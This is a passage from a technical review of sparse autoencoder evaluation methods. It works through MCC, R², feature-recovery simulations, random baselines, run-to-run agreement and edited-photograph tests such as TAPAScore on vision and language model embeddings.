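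The reported scores are also higher than the formula predicts. Joshi and colleagues list the reported and predicted scores for four ratios, but not the sample sizes. All four predictions match what the formula gives for ten units, which implies sample sizes of 100, 50, 20 and 10. For these sizes, one can calculate the average correlation between a factor and its best-matching unit, assuming normally distributed factors. The average MCC cannot exceed this value, because MCC must also match each factor to a different unit.

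| m/n | Implied samples | Formula | Most that MCC could average | Reported MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.3 |
| 0.2 | 50 | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.83 |
| 1.0 | 10 | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.95 |

The reported 0.83 is about twice what ten units and 20 samples could produce. Other sizes do not explain it either, because with at least two units and twice as many samples as units, the highest possible average is 0.67, for two units and four samples. Joshi and colleagues attribute the excess partly to the heavy tails of correlations in small samples, but it is a test statistic calculated from the correlation that has heavy tails. The correlation itself cannot exceed 1, and its tails are thinner than those of a normal distribution.

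Something else must have raised the scores, perhaps an extra step in the code. If the program first fitted a linear regression from the units to the factors on the same samples, noise would produce correlations of about √(m/n), or 0.32, 0.45, 0.71 and 1 for the four ratios. These are closer to the reported values and do depend on the ratio. This explanation is a guess, but the ratio does affect some other metrics. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) finds that metrics comparing two whole representations give unrelated ones higher similarity scores as their width grows relative to the number of samples.

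In any case, noise gets an MCC above zero, and noticeably so in small samples. For a particular benchmark, calculating the score of random units with the same m and n is safer than relying on a ratio of 0.1. For 20 units and 2,000 collages, the formula gives about 0.055, so noise could not produce a high MCC there.

### MCC and R² on the collages

Fel and colleagues score the collages by accuracy, but anyone with the activations could calculate MCC or R² from the same labels. The controlled tests apply to those scores only by analogy, because Joshi and colleagues say they did not cover discrete factors, such as whether an object is present in a collage, and that they tested hand-built representations rather than learned ones. Still, the algebra of correlations needs only means, variances and covariances, so it can be worked out directly for labels of 0 and 1.

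Drawing four different objects makes the labels slightly correlated. Each collage contains exactly four objects, so the sum of the c labels is always 4 and has no variance. Suppose every combination is equally likely, each label has variance V and each pair has covariance C. The variance of the sum is then

cV + c(c − 1)C = 0

and the correlation between any two labels is

C/V = −1/(c − 1)

The correlation between two object labels is −0.125 for nine objects and −0.053 for 20. This makes MCC slightly stricter, so the evenly mixed collages do not inflate it for merged units. For example, a unit whose activation is the number of rubies and emeralds in a collage would have a correlation of 0.71 with either label if the two labels were independent. The correlation is 0.69 in collages from a set of 20 gems and 0.66 in collages from a set of nine.

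The fixed sum has a larger effect on R². If a dictionary has perfect units for 19 of 20 gems and none for the ruby, a linear regression can still predict the ruby perfectly by subtracting the other 19 labels from 4, so R² is 1. This score is correct in the sense that the other units determine whether a ruby is present, but no unit detects rubies, and the subtraction would not work on photographs with varying numbers of objects. If the dictionary also has no unit for the emerald, the regression can recover only how many of the two gems are present. R² falls to 0.47 for each of them, but the average over all 20 gems is still 0.95.

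MCC can also be too low when labels are 0 or 1, because a correct unit's activation may vary with something the labels leave out, such as the gem's size or brightness. Suppose a unit's activation is 0 when there is no ruby and either 1 or 3, equally often, when there is one. A threshold between 0 and 1 detects rubies without error, but the activation's correlation with the ruby label is only 0.87 because the label is the same for activations of 1 and 3. Whether this should count against the unit depends on the purpose. The variation doesn't matter for finding rubies, but someone who wants the activation to mean only "ruby" would want to know what the variation represents.

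MCC reveals merged objects better than accuracy does. The earlier dictionary whose ten useful units each merge two gems has an accuracy of 0.83 but an MCC of only 0.33. Each useful unit has a correlation of 0.65 with either of its gems, but MCC matches each unit to only one gem and averages over all 20. MCC also distinguishes the two dictionaries that have an accuracy of 0.90. It is 0.67 for the one that detects every gem half the time and 0.50 for the one that finds ten gems perfectly and misses the other ten.

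This advantage depends on the even mixing. Suppose rubies and emeralds each appeared in a fifth of the new collages, and nine in ten collages with a ruby also had an emerald. The two labels would have a correlation of 0.875. Two identical units that each output the sum of the labels would have a correlation of 0.97 with both, so a dictionary that does not separate the two gems would get an almost perfect MCC.

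## Tests on simulated embeddings with known features

The collage labels record which objects each image contains, but not which direction each object has in the embedding. Researchers can know both if they generate the vectors directly instead of embedding images. They choose a direction for each of many features, pick a few features at random for each vector, multiply each direction by a random amount and add up the results. They can then compare a method's atoms with the true directions and its activations with the true amounts. However, these vectors are exact sums of fixed directions, and real embeddings may not be.

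### Good reconstruction with the wrong atoms

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space to serve as features. Each simulated vector combined an average of 20 features, in amounts scattered around 1. They trained four kinds of SAE, each with 3,200 units and a target of 20 active units to match the data.

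Two of the four were TopK and JumpReLU. The third, BatchTopK, keeps the largest activations across a batch of vectors, so some vectors get more active units than others. The fourth, a Matryoshka SAE, has nested groups of units and must reconstruct the input from each group alone, which pushes common, general features into the smallest group.

When all 3,200 features were equally common, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. BatchTopK had an atom with a cosine similarity above 0.8 for only 3 of them, while TopK recovered 99.9%. In a second version, feature frequencies ranged from about three per million vectors to about six per hundred. All four SAEs then explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three recovered only 7 to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

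These percentages weight rare and common features equally. In this distribution, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all feature appearances, and the most common 43% account for about 99%. So if each method recovered the most common features, TopK missed very few appearances, while the other three missed nearly half.

An explained variance of 71% is also easy to reach in such a crowded space, even with 3,200 random atoms that have nothing to do with the features. A vector can be approximated by subtracting the contribution of the closest atom, then repeating this on the remainder. In 100 dimensions, each step removes about 11% of the remaining squared length, so 20 steps remove around 90% of the original squared length. Good reconstruction is therefore very weak evidence that the atoms are right.

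Even TopK's 99.9% measures only how well the atoms were recovered, and a user with a nearly perfect dictionary could still get mostly false detections. If an encoder used the true directions as its weights and kept the 20 largest responses, only about a third of those 20 units would belong to features that are present, because a few of the roughly 3,180 absent features always overlap strongly with the sum of the present ones.

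### More realistic features in SynthSAEBench

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built their benchmark, SynthSAEBench, to resemble real models more closely. It has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with an average of 34 active at a time. A few features are common and most are rare. 10,880 of them belong to trees, where a child feature can be active only when its parent is. Only one child of each parent can be active at a time. For example, an animal can be a dog or a bird, but not both. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained SAEs with 4,096 units on 200 million vectors, using five random seeds for each setting.

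The matching-pursuit SAE picks atoms one at a time by the procedure described above, but with learned atoms. It explained the most variance of all the SAEs, yet its atoms and activations both matched the true features poorly. The Matryoshka SAE's atoms and activations matched the true features best, but it reconstructed the embeddings poorly.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso then represented the same features in fewer dimensions, which makes them overlap more. The other SAEs explained less variance, but the matching-pursuit SAE explained more, even though it recovered the features less well. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that this SAE exploits accidental overlaps between features. The random atoms above benefit from fewer dimensions in the same way, because the nearest atom is then likely to be closer.

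Even the best SAE was mediocre at detecting the features. The Matryoshka SAE's F1 peaked at about 0.88, while supervised linear probes averaged 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features. The comparison somewhat favours the probes, because each had its own tuned threshold, while an SAE unit counted as active whenever its activation was above zero. Still, the probes' scores show that most of the information the SAE missed was in the vectors.

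The SAE scores also don't reflect most of what the SAEs miss. With 4,096 units for 16,384 features, at least three quarters of the features cannot have a unit of their own. F1 and the benchmark's version of MCC are both averages over units, so neither falls because a feature has no unit. This version of MCC pairs atoms with true directions one to one and averages their cosines. Joshi and colleagues found the same problem when they removed factors from hand-built representations. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso chose the small dictionary deliberately, because they expect real models to have more features than any SAE has units.

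Korznikov and colleagues ran their own four SAEs on this benchmark and got a different ranking. With 20 active units, the average cosine between features and their closest match was 0.64 for TopK, 0.44 for JumpReLU, 0.32 for BatchTopK and 0.31 for Matryoshka, which had been the best of Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's SAEs. Korznikov and colleagues kept the settings from their own simulation, while Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tuned some settings for the benchmark and added a loss term to revive Matryoshka units that had stopped firing. The groups also measured recovery differently. A ranking from a single group, such as the one on the collages, therefore deserves caution.

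### Supplying the true dictionary

When an SAE fails, the cause could be its atoms or the encoder that computes its activations. Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) separated these causes in *Stop Probing, Start Coding* by giving a method the true dictionary. Their simulations had 50 to 10,000 features and always fewer dimensions than features. They also kept some combinations of features out of the training data. For example, the training data might pair feature 1 with feature 2 and feature 2 with feature 3, while the test data pairs feature 1 with feature 3.

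Instead of an encoder, they used FISTA, an algorithm that works out the activations for each vector separately. It starts from zero and makes repeated small corrections, balancing reconstruction error against the sum of the activations. They measured MCC between the activations and the true amounts. With the true dictionary, this oracle reached an MCC of at least 0.95 on familiar combinations and at least 0.83 on new ones, at every size they tried. A classifier using the oracle's activations also correctly classified whether the first feature was above 0.5 in about 97% of the new combinations. So the vectors contained enough information, and a method with the right atoms could extract it.

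Next they kept the atoms a trained SAE had learned and replaced only its encoder with FISTA. Recovery did not improve meaningfully, whether FISTA started from zero or from the SAE's activations, because changing the encoder cannot correct the directions of the atoms. Suppose a true feature has the direction (1, 0), but the learned atoms are (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). The only exact description of the feature then uses both atoms equally, whichever method computes the activations.

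An older approach also uses FISTA to learn the dictionary, alternating between updating the activations and the atoms. With 100 features in 47 dimensions, its MCC rose from about 0.5 to 0.98 once it had 1,000 training vectors. More data did not close the gap for the SAEs. But with 10,000 features, the older method's MCC fell to about 0.3. Barin-Pacela and colleagues conclude that learning the dictionary is the main obstacle at large scale.

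The collages are well below that scale, so the older approach might do well on them if their embeddings are sums of object vectors. None of the twelve methods that Fel and colleagues tested learns a dictionary this way. Testing the older approach too would show whether finding the objects requires an archetypal constraint or just a different way of training.

### Anchoring atoms to known features

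The Linear Representation Bench of Tang and colleagues is much less crowded, with 1,000 features in 768 dimensions. Each feature is active in about 1% of the vectors. The SAEs have 16,000 units, or 16 for every feature. A feature counts as recovered if its cosine similarity with its best match is above 0.95.

The benchmark also tests feature anchoring, a remedy that ties some units to known directions. The scores in the table cover only the features that were not anchors, so any gain comes from better recovery of those features.

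| SAE | Recovered | Recovered with anchoring | Average best cosine | Average with anchoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla | 0% | 0% | 0.205 | 0.246 |
| JumpReLU | 0% | 0% | 0.237 | 0.333 |
| TopK | 84.9% | 87.6% | 0.983 | 0.986 |
| BatchTopK | 84.8% | 89.4% | 0.981 | 0.988 |
| Matryoshka | 83.7% | 87.3% | 0.982 | 0.985 |

Anchoring adds three to five percentage points where recovery was already good, but it fixes neither of the two failures. The vanilla SAE's 0.205 is close to chance, since the nearest of 16,000 random vectors would have a cosine of about 0.15. However, Tang and colleagues compare the true features with the encoder's weights, not with the atoms, so an SAE might have better atoms than this score indicates.

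The gain was far larger on CLIP embeddings, where class averages stood in for the true directions. For TopK, the share of classes with a match above 0.95 rose from 0% to 24%, or about 240 of the 1,000 classes, although there were only 30 anchors. The SAE may have learned the classes without anchors better, but the class averages may also resemble one another. If the embeddings are not centred, all class averages share a large common part, so a unit close to one average is close to many. Comparing the class averages with each other would show how much of the gain this explains.

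BatchTopK recovered 85% of the features in this benchmark but only 3 of 3,200 in the first simulation, even though this benchmark used a stricter threshold. Its features are also less crowded, and its dictionary has many spare units. A method's recovery rate in one setting is therefore not a reliable guide to its rate in another.

### Partly random SAEs on real activations

Real activations have no list of true features, so researchers judge SAEs by indirect scores. Korznikov and colleagues checked whether these scores differ between a trained SAE and one with random parts. They trained SAEs with 73,728 units on Gemma-2-2B, a small language model, and compared them with three baselines. The first had random atoms that stayed fixed during training. In the second, the atoms could change, but each had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. The third had random encoder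 weights.

The interpretability score measures how well a language model can predict which passages activate a unit, using a description that another model wrote from the examples that activate it most strongly. The trained SAE scored 0.90 and the best baseline 0.87, while guessing would score 0.50. The table gives three other scores for BatchTopK. Probing measures how well the single best unit detects a property such as sentiment. Editing measures whether changing activations can alter one fact, such as the country Paris is in, without altering others, such as the language people speak there.

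| Version | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Atoms near random start | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Fixed random atoms | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Fixed random encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

Korznikov and colleagues overstate their results when they write that the baselines "match fully-trained SAEs". Their headline figures use the best baseline for each score separately, and no single baseline comes close to the trained SAEs on every score. The baseline with fixed random atoms nearly matches them in probing but does much worse in editing. Across two types of SAE and three sets of activations, the trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing.

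The baseline that scores best in editing is also less random than it sounds, because its atoms can learn a great deal while staying near their starting directions. An atom with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting direction can have a cosine of 0.6 with any feature at right angles to that direction, whereas two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. The atoms still cannot line up exactly with a feature. When they were kept at a cosine of 0.95 to their starting directions, which allows a cosine of 0.31 with such a feature, probing fell to 0.637 and editing to 0.681.

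The fixed random atoms are a cleaner test. Among more than 70,000 units, some will detect sentiment fairly well by chance, so a good probing score does not show that an SAE learned a unit for sentiment. Such chance matches are much less likely with the collages, where each dictionary has at most 20 units.

The same researchers also compared trained SAEs from four layers of CLIP with untrained copies that had random weights, displaying the photographs that activated units in each. Some trained units in layers 3 and 9 had clearer themes than the random ones, but many in layers 5 and 7 were ambiguous. The researchers gave no scores, so this comparison shows at most that the difference is not always obvious to the eye.

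### Agreement between runs as a substitute for ground truth

If agreement between training runs tracked recovery of the true concepts, researchers could use it to check a dictionary method on natural photographs whose concepts are unknown. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) propose this use in *Position*. They measure agreement much as Fel and colleagues do, but with absolute cosines. In simulations, they also compute the same score between the learned atoms and the true features.

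Their first simulation has 16 features in eight dimensions, with three active at a time and 50,000 vectors. The SAEs have 16 units, and TopK keeps exactly three active. TopK's atoms reached an average cosine similarity of 0.97 with the true features, compared with 0.63 for a standard SAE. For both kinds of SAE, agreement between runs followed the same trend as true recovery during training and ended at a similar value.

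This is weaker support than it appears. In eight dimensions, 16 random vectors matched one to one with 16 others have an average absolute cosine of about 0.6, so the standard SAE's 0.63 is roughly what a dictionary unrelated to the truth would get. Two unrelated dictionaries would also agree with each other at about 0.6. If both runs find the true features, they must agree with each other. The simulation therefore compares a method near chance with one that is nearly perfect, and the two scores have to coincide in both cases.

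A method can give the same wrong answer every time. PCA, for example, finds the same components in every run on the same data, apart from their signs, so its agreement is perfect, but it scores well below the archetypal SAEs on the collages. Two SAEs with the same fixed random atoms would also agree perfectly without having learned any atoms. Shared starting points are a milder form of this problem and may have raised RA-SAE's agreement.

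Low agreement between runs is more informative. If every atom in two runs has a cosine of at least 0.97 with its true feature, each atom is within about 14 degrees of that feature. Matched atoms are then within about 28 degrees of each other, so agreement is at least 0.88. If agreement is lower, at least one run has missed some features by more than 14 degrees.

On language-model activations, Song and colleagues report agreement of about 0.80 between TopK runs. Random dictionaries would agree far less in a space of hundreds of dimensions, so this agreement reflects something real about the data or the training. They also found that atoms with higher agreement tend to get more similar descriptions. This makes those atoms more useful to researchers who want to reuse each other's descriptions, but two runs can share both an atom that blends concepts and its description. Song and colleagues warn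 that archetypal constraints may make dictionaries more stable but less able to represent the data.

### From simulated vectors to image embeddings

The simulations differ enormously in how hard they make recovery. The estimate from compressed sensing leaves out a constant factor, and Barin-Pacela and colleagues found it to be about 2 in their tests. Recovery then needs roughly

2k log(n/k)

dimensions for n features with k active at once (log is the natural logarithm). The last column of the table applies this rule to each setting, using DINOv2's 768 dimensions for the collages.

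| Setting | Features | Active at once | Dimensions | Dimensions by the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korznikov and colleagues | 3,200 | 20 | 100 | 203 |
| Chanin and Garriga-Alonso | 16,384 | 34 | 768 | 420 |
| Barin-Pacela and colleagues, one setting | 100 | 10 | 47 | 46 |
| Tang and colleagues | 1,000 | 10 | 768 | 92 |
| Song and colleagues | 16 | 3 | 8 | 10 |
| Collages with 20 objects | 20 | 4 | 768 | 13 |

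By this rule, the simulation of Korznikov and colleagues has only half the required dimensions, so even a method given the true dictionary might be unable to tell which features are active. TopK still found nearly all the atoms when features were equally common. Evidently, a method can find the atoms in some settings where the activations can't be recovered.

The collage embeddings have about sixty times as many dimensions as the rule requires, so a shortage of dimensions cannot explain why ordinary SAEs do poorly on them. TopK recovered 85% of 1,000 features from vectors with the same number of dimensions, but it averages only 0.81 on DINOv2 embeddings of collages of at most 20 objects.

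Several other differences might explain this. The collage test has only 2,000 training vectors and no spare units. Each object appears in at least a fifth of the collages, while each feature in the Linear Representation Bench appears in about a hundredth of the vectors, so the collages are much less sparse. A collage's embedding also may not be a sum of object vectors.

That last possibility limits what any of these simulations can show about vision models. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe their benchmark as a lower bound, because an SAE that fails when features are linear by construction is very unlikely to succeed on real data. This argument holds only if the simulation is no harder than real data in other respects, and nobody knows how many features language models or image embeddings have, or how much those features overlap. Success in a simulation is also limited evidence, since a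 vision model might represent a property, such as an object's orientation, along a curve that no single direction can capture. Most of this work is also about language models, and neither of the two tests on CLIP had known features.

A simulation that copies the collages would help separate these explanations. It would add four of 20 random directions in 768 dimensions at a time, with equal weight, to produce 2,000 training vectors for the same twelve methods. If TopK still scored about 0.8, the small training set, the lack of spare units or the tuning would be enough to explain its result on the collages. If it scored close to 1, its lower score on the collages would have to come from something in the real embeddings that the sum of object vectors leaves out.

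## Tests on annotated and edited photographs

Labelled photographs are a compromise between simulated vectors and unlabelled images, because their embeddings are real and people have recorded at least part of what they show. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) matched units to the labels in two such collections, then edited the photographs to see whether the matched units responded.

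One objection to the collages of Fel and colleagues is that they lack visual richness, which may make them unsuitable for evaluating larger SAEs. The objection is fair, since no collage dictionary has more than 20 atoms. But collages offer full control over their contents, because the list of objects is complete and a program can mix them evenly. In photographs, a computer keyboard often appears with a mouse, so a unit for desks could match both labels.

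The first collection, CUB, contains photographs of birds with 312 possible attributes, such as bill shape and breast pattern, about 32 of which apply to the average photograph. The second, COCO, contains everyday scenes with labels for 80 kinds of object. Klotz and colleagues embedded both with CLIP and a small DINOv2, and trained TopK, BatchTopK, Matryoshka and JumpReLU SAEs with 128 to 4,096 units. They did not include an archetypal SAE, so we can't tell from their results whether its lead on the collages would carry over to photographs.

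### Matching several units to one label

Klotz and colleagues count a unit as active whenever its activation is above zero, so unlike the collage benchmark, they don't use the labels to choose a threshold. They use F1 to measure how well a unit matches a label. The simplest procedure picks the unit with the highest F1 for each label, but this works badly if the dictionary has split a concept among several units.

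Their alternative, Fully-Binary Matching Pursuit (FBMP), builds a small group of units for each label. It can choose them by a variant of F1 that gives more weight to precision P than to recall R:

F_β = (1 + β²)PR / (β²P + R)

With β = 1 this is ordinary F1. Klotz and colleagues recommend β = 0.5. Suppose that the first five of ten photographs show a dog, and that a dictionary has these three units:

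| Unit | Active on photographs | F1 | F₀.₅, first round | F₀.₅, second round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing dogs | 1–3 | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0 |
| Sitting dogs | 4–5 | 0.57 | 0.77 | 1 |
| Animals | 1–8 | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.29 |

By F1 alone, the best match for "dog" is the animal unit. FBMP with β = 0.5 starts with the unit for standing dogs and removes photographs 1 to 3 from the target. The unit for sitting dogs exactly matches the remaining photographs, 4 and 5, so FBMP adds it to the group. The group is active when either unit is, so it matches the label perfectly (F1 = 1). The procedure stops when adding another unit would not improve the group's F1, or when the group reaches its maximum size, normally three.

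Removing the photographs already covered raises the score substantially. For a Matryoshka SAE with 256 units on COCO, groups of up to ten units chosen by FBMP scored 0.34 above an untrained SAE. Taking the ten units with the best individual F1 scores gave a margin of 0.08, because many of them added false alarms.

FBMP suits a concept split into cases, such as standing and sitting dogs, but not one that requires two properties at once. Klotz and colleagues give the example of a striped belly, with one unit for stripes and another for the belly. A group is active whenever any of its members is, so a group containing both units would also be active on striped wings and plain bellies.

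The matching score is the average F1 of the groups over all labels. Even an untrained SAE gets some credit, and its score rose with dictionary size on both collections and both vision models, because a larger dictionary offers more chances of a lucky match. Klotz and colleagues therefore subtract the score of an untrained SAE of the same size, matched in the same way:

ΔMATCHScore = MATCHScore(trained) − MATCHScore(untrained)

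This is the kind of baseline that the collage tables lack.

### Editing one attribute at a time

A unit can match a label because it detects something that usually appears with the labelled object. One unit in a TopK SAE best matched COCO's label "sports ball". The four photographs that activated it most were all tennis scenes, and one showed no ball. Erasing the ball from a tennis photograph should deactivate a unit for balls, but a unit for tennis could stay active.

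Klotz and colleagues made pairs of photographs to test this. For synCUB, they used the image-editing model FLUX.2 to change one attribute of a bird, such as turning a plain breast into a spotted one, with a photograph of a bird that had the new attribute as a guide. For synCOCO, the model removed every instance of one kind of object from a COCO scene. They did not add objects, because a car in place of a table would often look absurd. After discarding faulty edits, they had 2,933 bird pairs and 2,534 scene pairs.

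For each pair and each matched group of units, the response is

δ = (active after the edit) − (active before the edit)

where each term is 1 if any unit in the group is active and 0 otherwise. Averaging over all pairs gives Δ_add for the attributes that the edits added and Δ_rem for those they removed. The Targeted Attribute Perturbation Alignment Score is

TAPAScore = Δ_add − Δ_rem

Suppose ten edits turn plain breasts into spotted ones. The group for "spotted" becomes active in six pairs and inactive in one, so Δ_add is 0.5. The group for "plain" becomes inactive in four pairs and active in none, so Δ_rem is −0.4. TAPAScore is then 0.9 out of a possible 2. On synCOCO, which has only removals, the maximum is 1.

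### Trained and untrained SAEs

Klotz and colleagues tested whether each score could distinguish trained SAEs from an untrained TopK SAE and from random activations. The matching score was clearly lower for both baselines, with or without FBMP, and TAPAScore was almost zero for both.

Three existing scores did worse. The MonoSemanticity score, which measures how similar a unit's activating images are, hardly changed on either collection. The Feature Monosemanticity Score, which uses a predictor trained to relate units to attributes, separated the trained SAEs on COCO but not on CUB. CKNNA, which measures whether neighbouring embeddings remain neighbours in the activations, was higher for the untrained SAE than for the trained ones. This can happen because multiplying embeddings by a random matrix roughly preserves the distances between them.

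These results are consistent with the language-model experiments in which partly random SAEs scored well on some common measures. A score must at least distinguish trained from untrained SAEs, but one that does could still rank two trained SAEs in the wrong order.

As an upper reference, Klotz and colleagues trained a supervised probe for each attribute on the embeddings. On CUB, every SAE scored well below the probes. The embeddings therefore contain attribute information that neither single SAE units nor groups of three isolate. Some gap is expected because each probe was trained on the labels for its attribute and the SAEs were not.

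### Better matches with weaker responses

Matching and response to edits did not always favour the same dictionary size. These are the results with CLIP embeddings and FBMP:

| SAE | Matching on birds | Response to bird edits | Response to scene edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | Best at 512 units | Similar to matching | Falls in large dictionaries |
| Matryoshka | Best at 256 | Similar to matching | Best at 2,048 |
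| TopK | Best at 2,048 | Peaks early, then falls sharply | Falls in large dictionaries |
| JumpReLU | Best at 4,096 | Roughly level | Falls only at 4,096 |

On the COCO scenes, matching improved with size for all four SAEs, then levelled off, mostly between 512 and 1,024 units. Klotz and colleagues conclude that moderate sizes are the best compromise and that too many units can make an SAE less interpretable. The pattern was weaker with DINOv2, where the decline on synCOCO was mild and the Matryoshka SAE responded best to bird edits at the largest sizes.

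Klotz and colleagues also compared the two scores across SAE types and sizes. On the birds, SAEs with better matching tended to respond better to edits. On the COCO scenes, the correlation was near zero with FBMP and negative when each label had only one unit. In their list of contributions, they say that the scores are positively correlated, without mentioning this exception. Four types and six sizes make only 24 points, so a correlation weaker than about 0.4 in either direction could easily be chance. Even so, the COCO results don't support using the matching score to predict which SAE will respond best to edits.

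The weaker response in large dictionaries could come from low recall rather than from units that detect the wrong thing. On synCOCO, a group can become inactive only if it was active before the edit, so TAPAScore cannot exceed the group's recall on the original photographs. Suppose a small dictionary has a group that matches "dog" with precision and recall of 0.5, and so an F1 of 0.5. A larger dictionary has a group that is active on 40% of the dog photographs and no others. The larger dictionary has a higher F1, 0.57, but its TAPAScore can be at most 0.4, while the small dictionary's could reach 0.5.

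Larger dictionaries probably have narrower units. With 32 units active per photograph, the average unit is active on 25% of photographs in a dictionary of 128 and on 0.8% in one of 4,096. Klotz and colleagues could check this explanation by measuring responses only in pairs where the matched group was active before the removal. If units in larger dictionaries still responded less, they would more probably depend on the surroundings than on the object.

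Some of the decline on CUB may also come from its small training set of about 6,000 photographs. As the dictionaries grew, BatchTopK and Matryoshka reconstructed unseen bird embeddings less accurately, which Klotz and colleagues interpret as overfitting. The dictionary sizes that work best on CUB might therefore be too small for an SAE trained on millions of images.

### The monosemanticity score

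The MonoSemanticity score (MS) needs no labels. Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, designed it to measure whether the images that activate a unit resemble one another. They rescale the unit's activations to run from 0 to 1 and take a weighted average over all pairs of images:

MS = Σ aₙaₘsₙₘ / Σ aₙaₘ

Here aₙ is the rescaled activation on image n, and sₙₘ is the cosine similarity between images n and m in the embeddings of a separate vision model, usually DINOv2. Suppose a unit has activations of 1 on two images of koalas and 0.5 on an image of a bus. The koala images have a similarity of 0.9 to each other and 0.1 to the bus image. The koala pair has weight 1 and the other two pairs have weight 0.5 each, so MS is 0.5. Without the bus image, it would be 0.9.

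To test whether people agree with the MS score, Pach and colleagues showed online workers two grids, each containing the 16 photographs that most activated one unit, and asked which grid looked more focused on a single thing. The 71 participants answered 1,000 questions, with three answers per question. The majority of the three answers favored the unit with the higher score 82.8% of the time. Agreement was 100% when the scores differed by 0.8 to 0.9, but only 56.6% when they differed by less than 0.1, where guessing would give 50%.

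Klotz and colleagues averaged MS over all units and found little difference between trained, untrained and random activations. They concede that monosemanticity scores were not designed to grade a whole SAE. This is a reasonable defence of MS, since the user study compared pairs of units, not averages. But Pach and colleagues suggest that averaging the scores over a layer can show the overall quality of what an SAE has learned. The finding counts against that use, but not against using MS to pick out focused units.

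CUB may also be a particularly hard test for MS because every photograph shows a bird, so even a random selection has much in common. A high MS also does not imply high recall. A unit active on only two nearly identical koala photographs would score close to 1, even if it missed every other koala.

### Matching a concept and controlling it

TAPAScore measures how a unit responds when the image is changed. To learn whether a model uses the unit, researchers have to change the unit itself and observe what the model does. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) did this in *From Isolation to Entanglement* with two small language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. They tested directly whether a unit that matches one concept can be used to change that concept alone, although their evidence is about text, not images.

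One test used sentences generated with known voice, tense, sentiment and subject area. By the DCI metrics, most SAE units were sensitive to only one concept, though each concept was spread over several units. A classifier generally stopped improving after it had about ten units. So far, the dictionary seems to have separated the concepts but split each of them.

Mueller and colleagues then took the unit that correlated best with each value, such as "past tense" or "positive sentiment", and set it to five times its maximum activation. Probes on the model's last layer measured how the log-odds of every value changed. The selectivity of a unit is

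|change in its own value| / Σ |changes in the values of other concepts|

The averages ranged from 0.25 to 0.84, depending on the model, the SAE and how strongly two of the concepts correlated in the training data. In every case, the side effects together were larger than the intended effect, but they were spread over about eight other values. The average side effect was roughly 15% of the intended effect at a score of 0.84, and about half of it at 0.25. A unit that changed everything equally would score about 0.13.

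When Mueller and colleagues changed two units at once, the result was almost exactly the sum of the separate effects (R² of at least 0.98), so the side effects do not come from units interfering with each other. Choosing units by their estimated influence on the output instead of their correlation with the concept made the effects stronger but slightly less selective. However, five times the maximum activation is an extreme change, and a smaller one might have been more selective.

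Pach and colleagues changed units in an SAE on CLIP's image encoder and fed the result to LLaVA, a model that answers questions about pictures. When they increased a unit's activation, a language model judged that the unit's concept appeared in 48.7% of the answers, and that 42.4% of all answers both included the concept and followed the instructions. A unit for golden retrievers could make LLaVA mention any kind of dog, possibly because LLaVA doesn't distinguish breeds as finely as the SAE does. According to *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), the gap between detecting and controlling a concept is still largely unexplored in vision models.

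The score on the collages measures only detection, so even a unit that detects rubies perfectly might not be a good way to change what a vision model does with rubies.

### Missing labels and imperfect edits

All the matching scores depend on which properties people chose to label and how carefully they labeled them. For the label "orange upperparts", three of the four photographs that most activated the matched units showed orange birds that were not labeled as having orange upperparts, because the orange was on the underside. The units had apparently learned "orange" without the location. For "striped breast", a matched photograph showed stripes, but its label was wrong. Both kinds of mismatch count as false alarms, although only the units for orange differ from the intended concept.

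A unit can also accurately detect something that the dataset doesn't label. The tennis unit may be an excellent detector of tennis, but COCO has no tennis label, so the unit can be scored only as a poor detector of balls or rackets. Klotz and colleagues suspect that some unmatched units represent backgrounds or simple visual properties that are important to the vision model. Their matching score averages over labels, not units, so a unit that correctly detects an unlabelled property doesn't raise the score.

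*A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) proposes comparing directions instead of activations, judging an SAE by how well its directions approximate or contain those of a model trained on human labels. This would address the collages' lack of known atoms, but the reference directions would cover only concepts that people had labelled.

Editing also introduces errors. If FLUX.2 fails to remove an object, a unit that correctly detects the object stays active, which lowers its score. If FLUX.2 erases a tennis racket along with the ball, a unit that detects rackets may score well as a ball detector. Klotz and colleagues checked every pair in synCOCO by hand and rejected 36% of those that an automatic classifier had passed, mostly because part of the object remained.

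They checked synCUB less thoroughly. They looked only at the pairs that the classifier had flagged, about 54% of the total, and removed 130. In a later blind check, they rejected 20.7% of a sample of flagged pairs and 10.7% of a sample of unflagged ones. By the stricter standard of that check, about one in eight of the bird pairs they kept would be faulty.

Klotz and colleagues also measured how often the matched groups changed for attributes that an edit was supposed to leave alone. The average was 0.12 on synCOCO and 0.21 on synCUB, which they consider low. But most groups are inactive most of the time, so they would rarely change even between unrelated photographs. A group active on a random 10% of photographs, about the frequency of an average CUB attribute, would differ between two random photographs only 18% of the time. To show that 0.21 is low, Klotz and colleagues would need to report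 the same measurement for unrelated pairs of birds.

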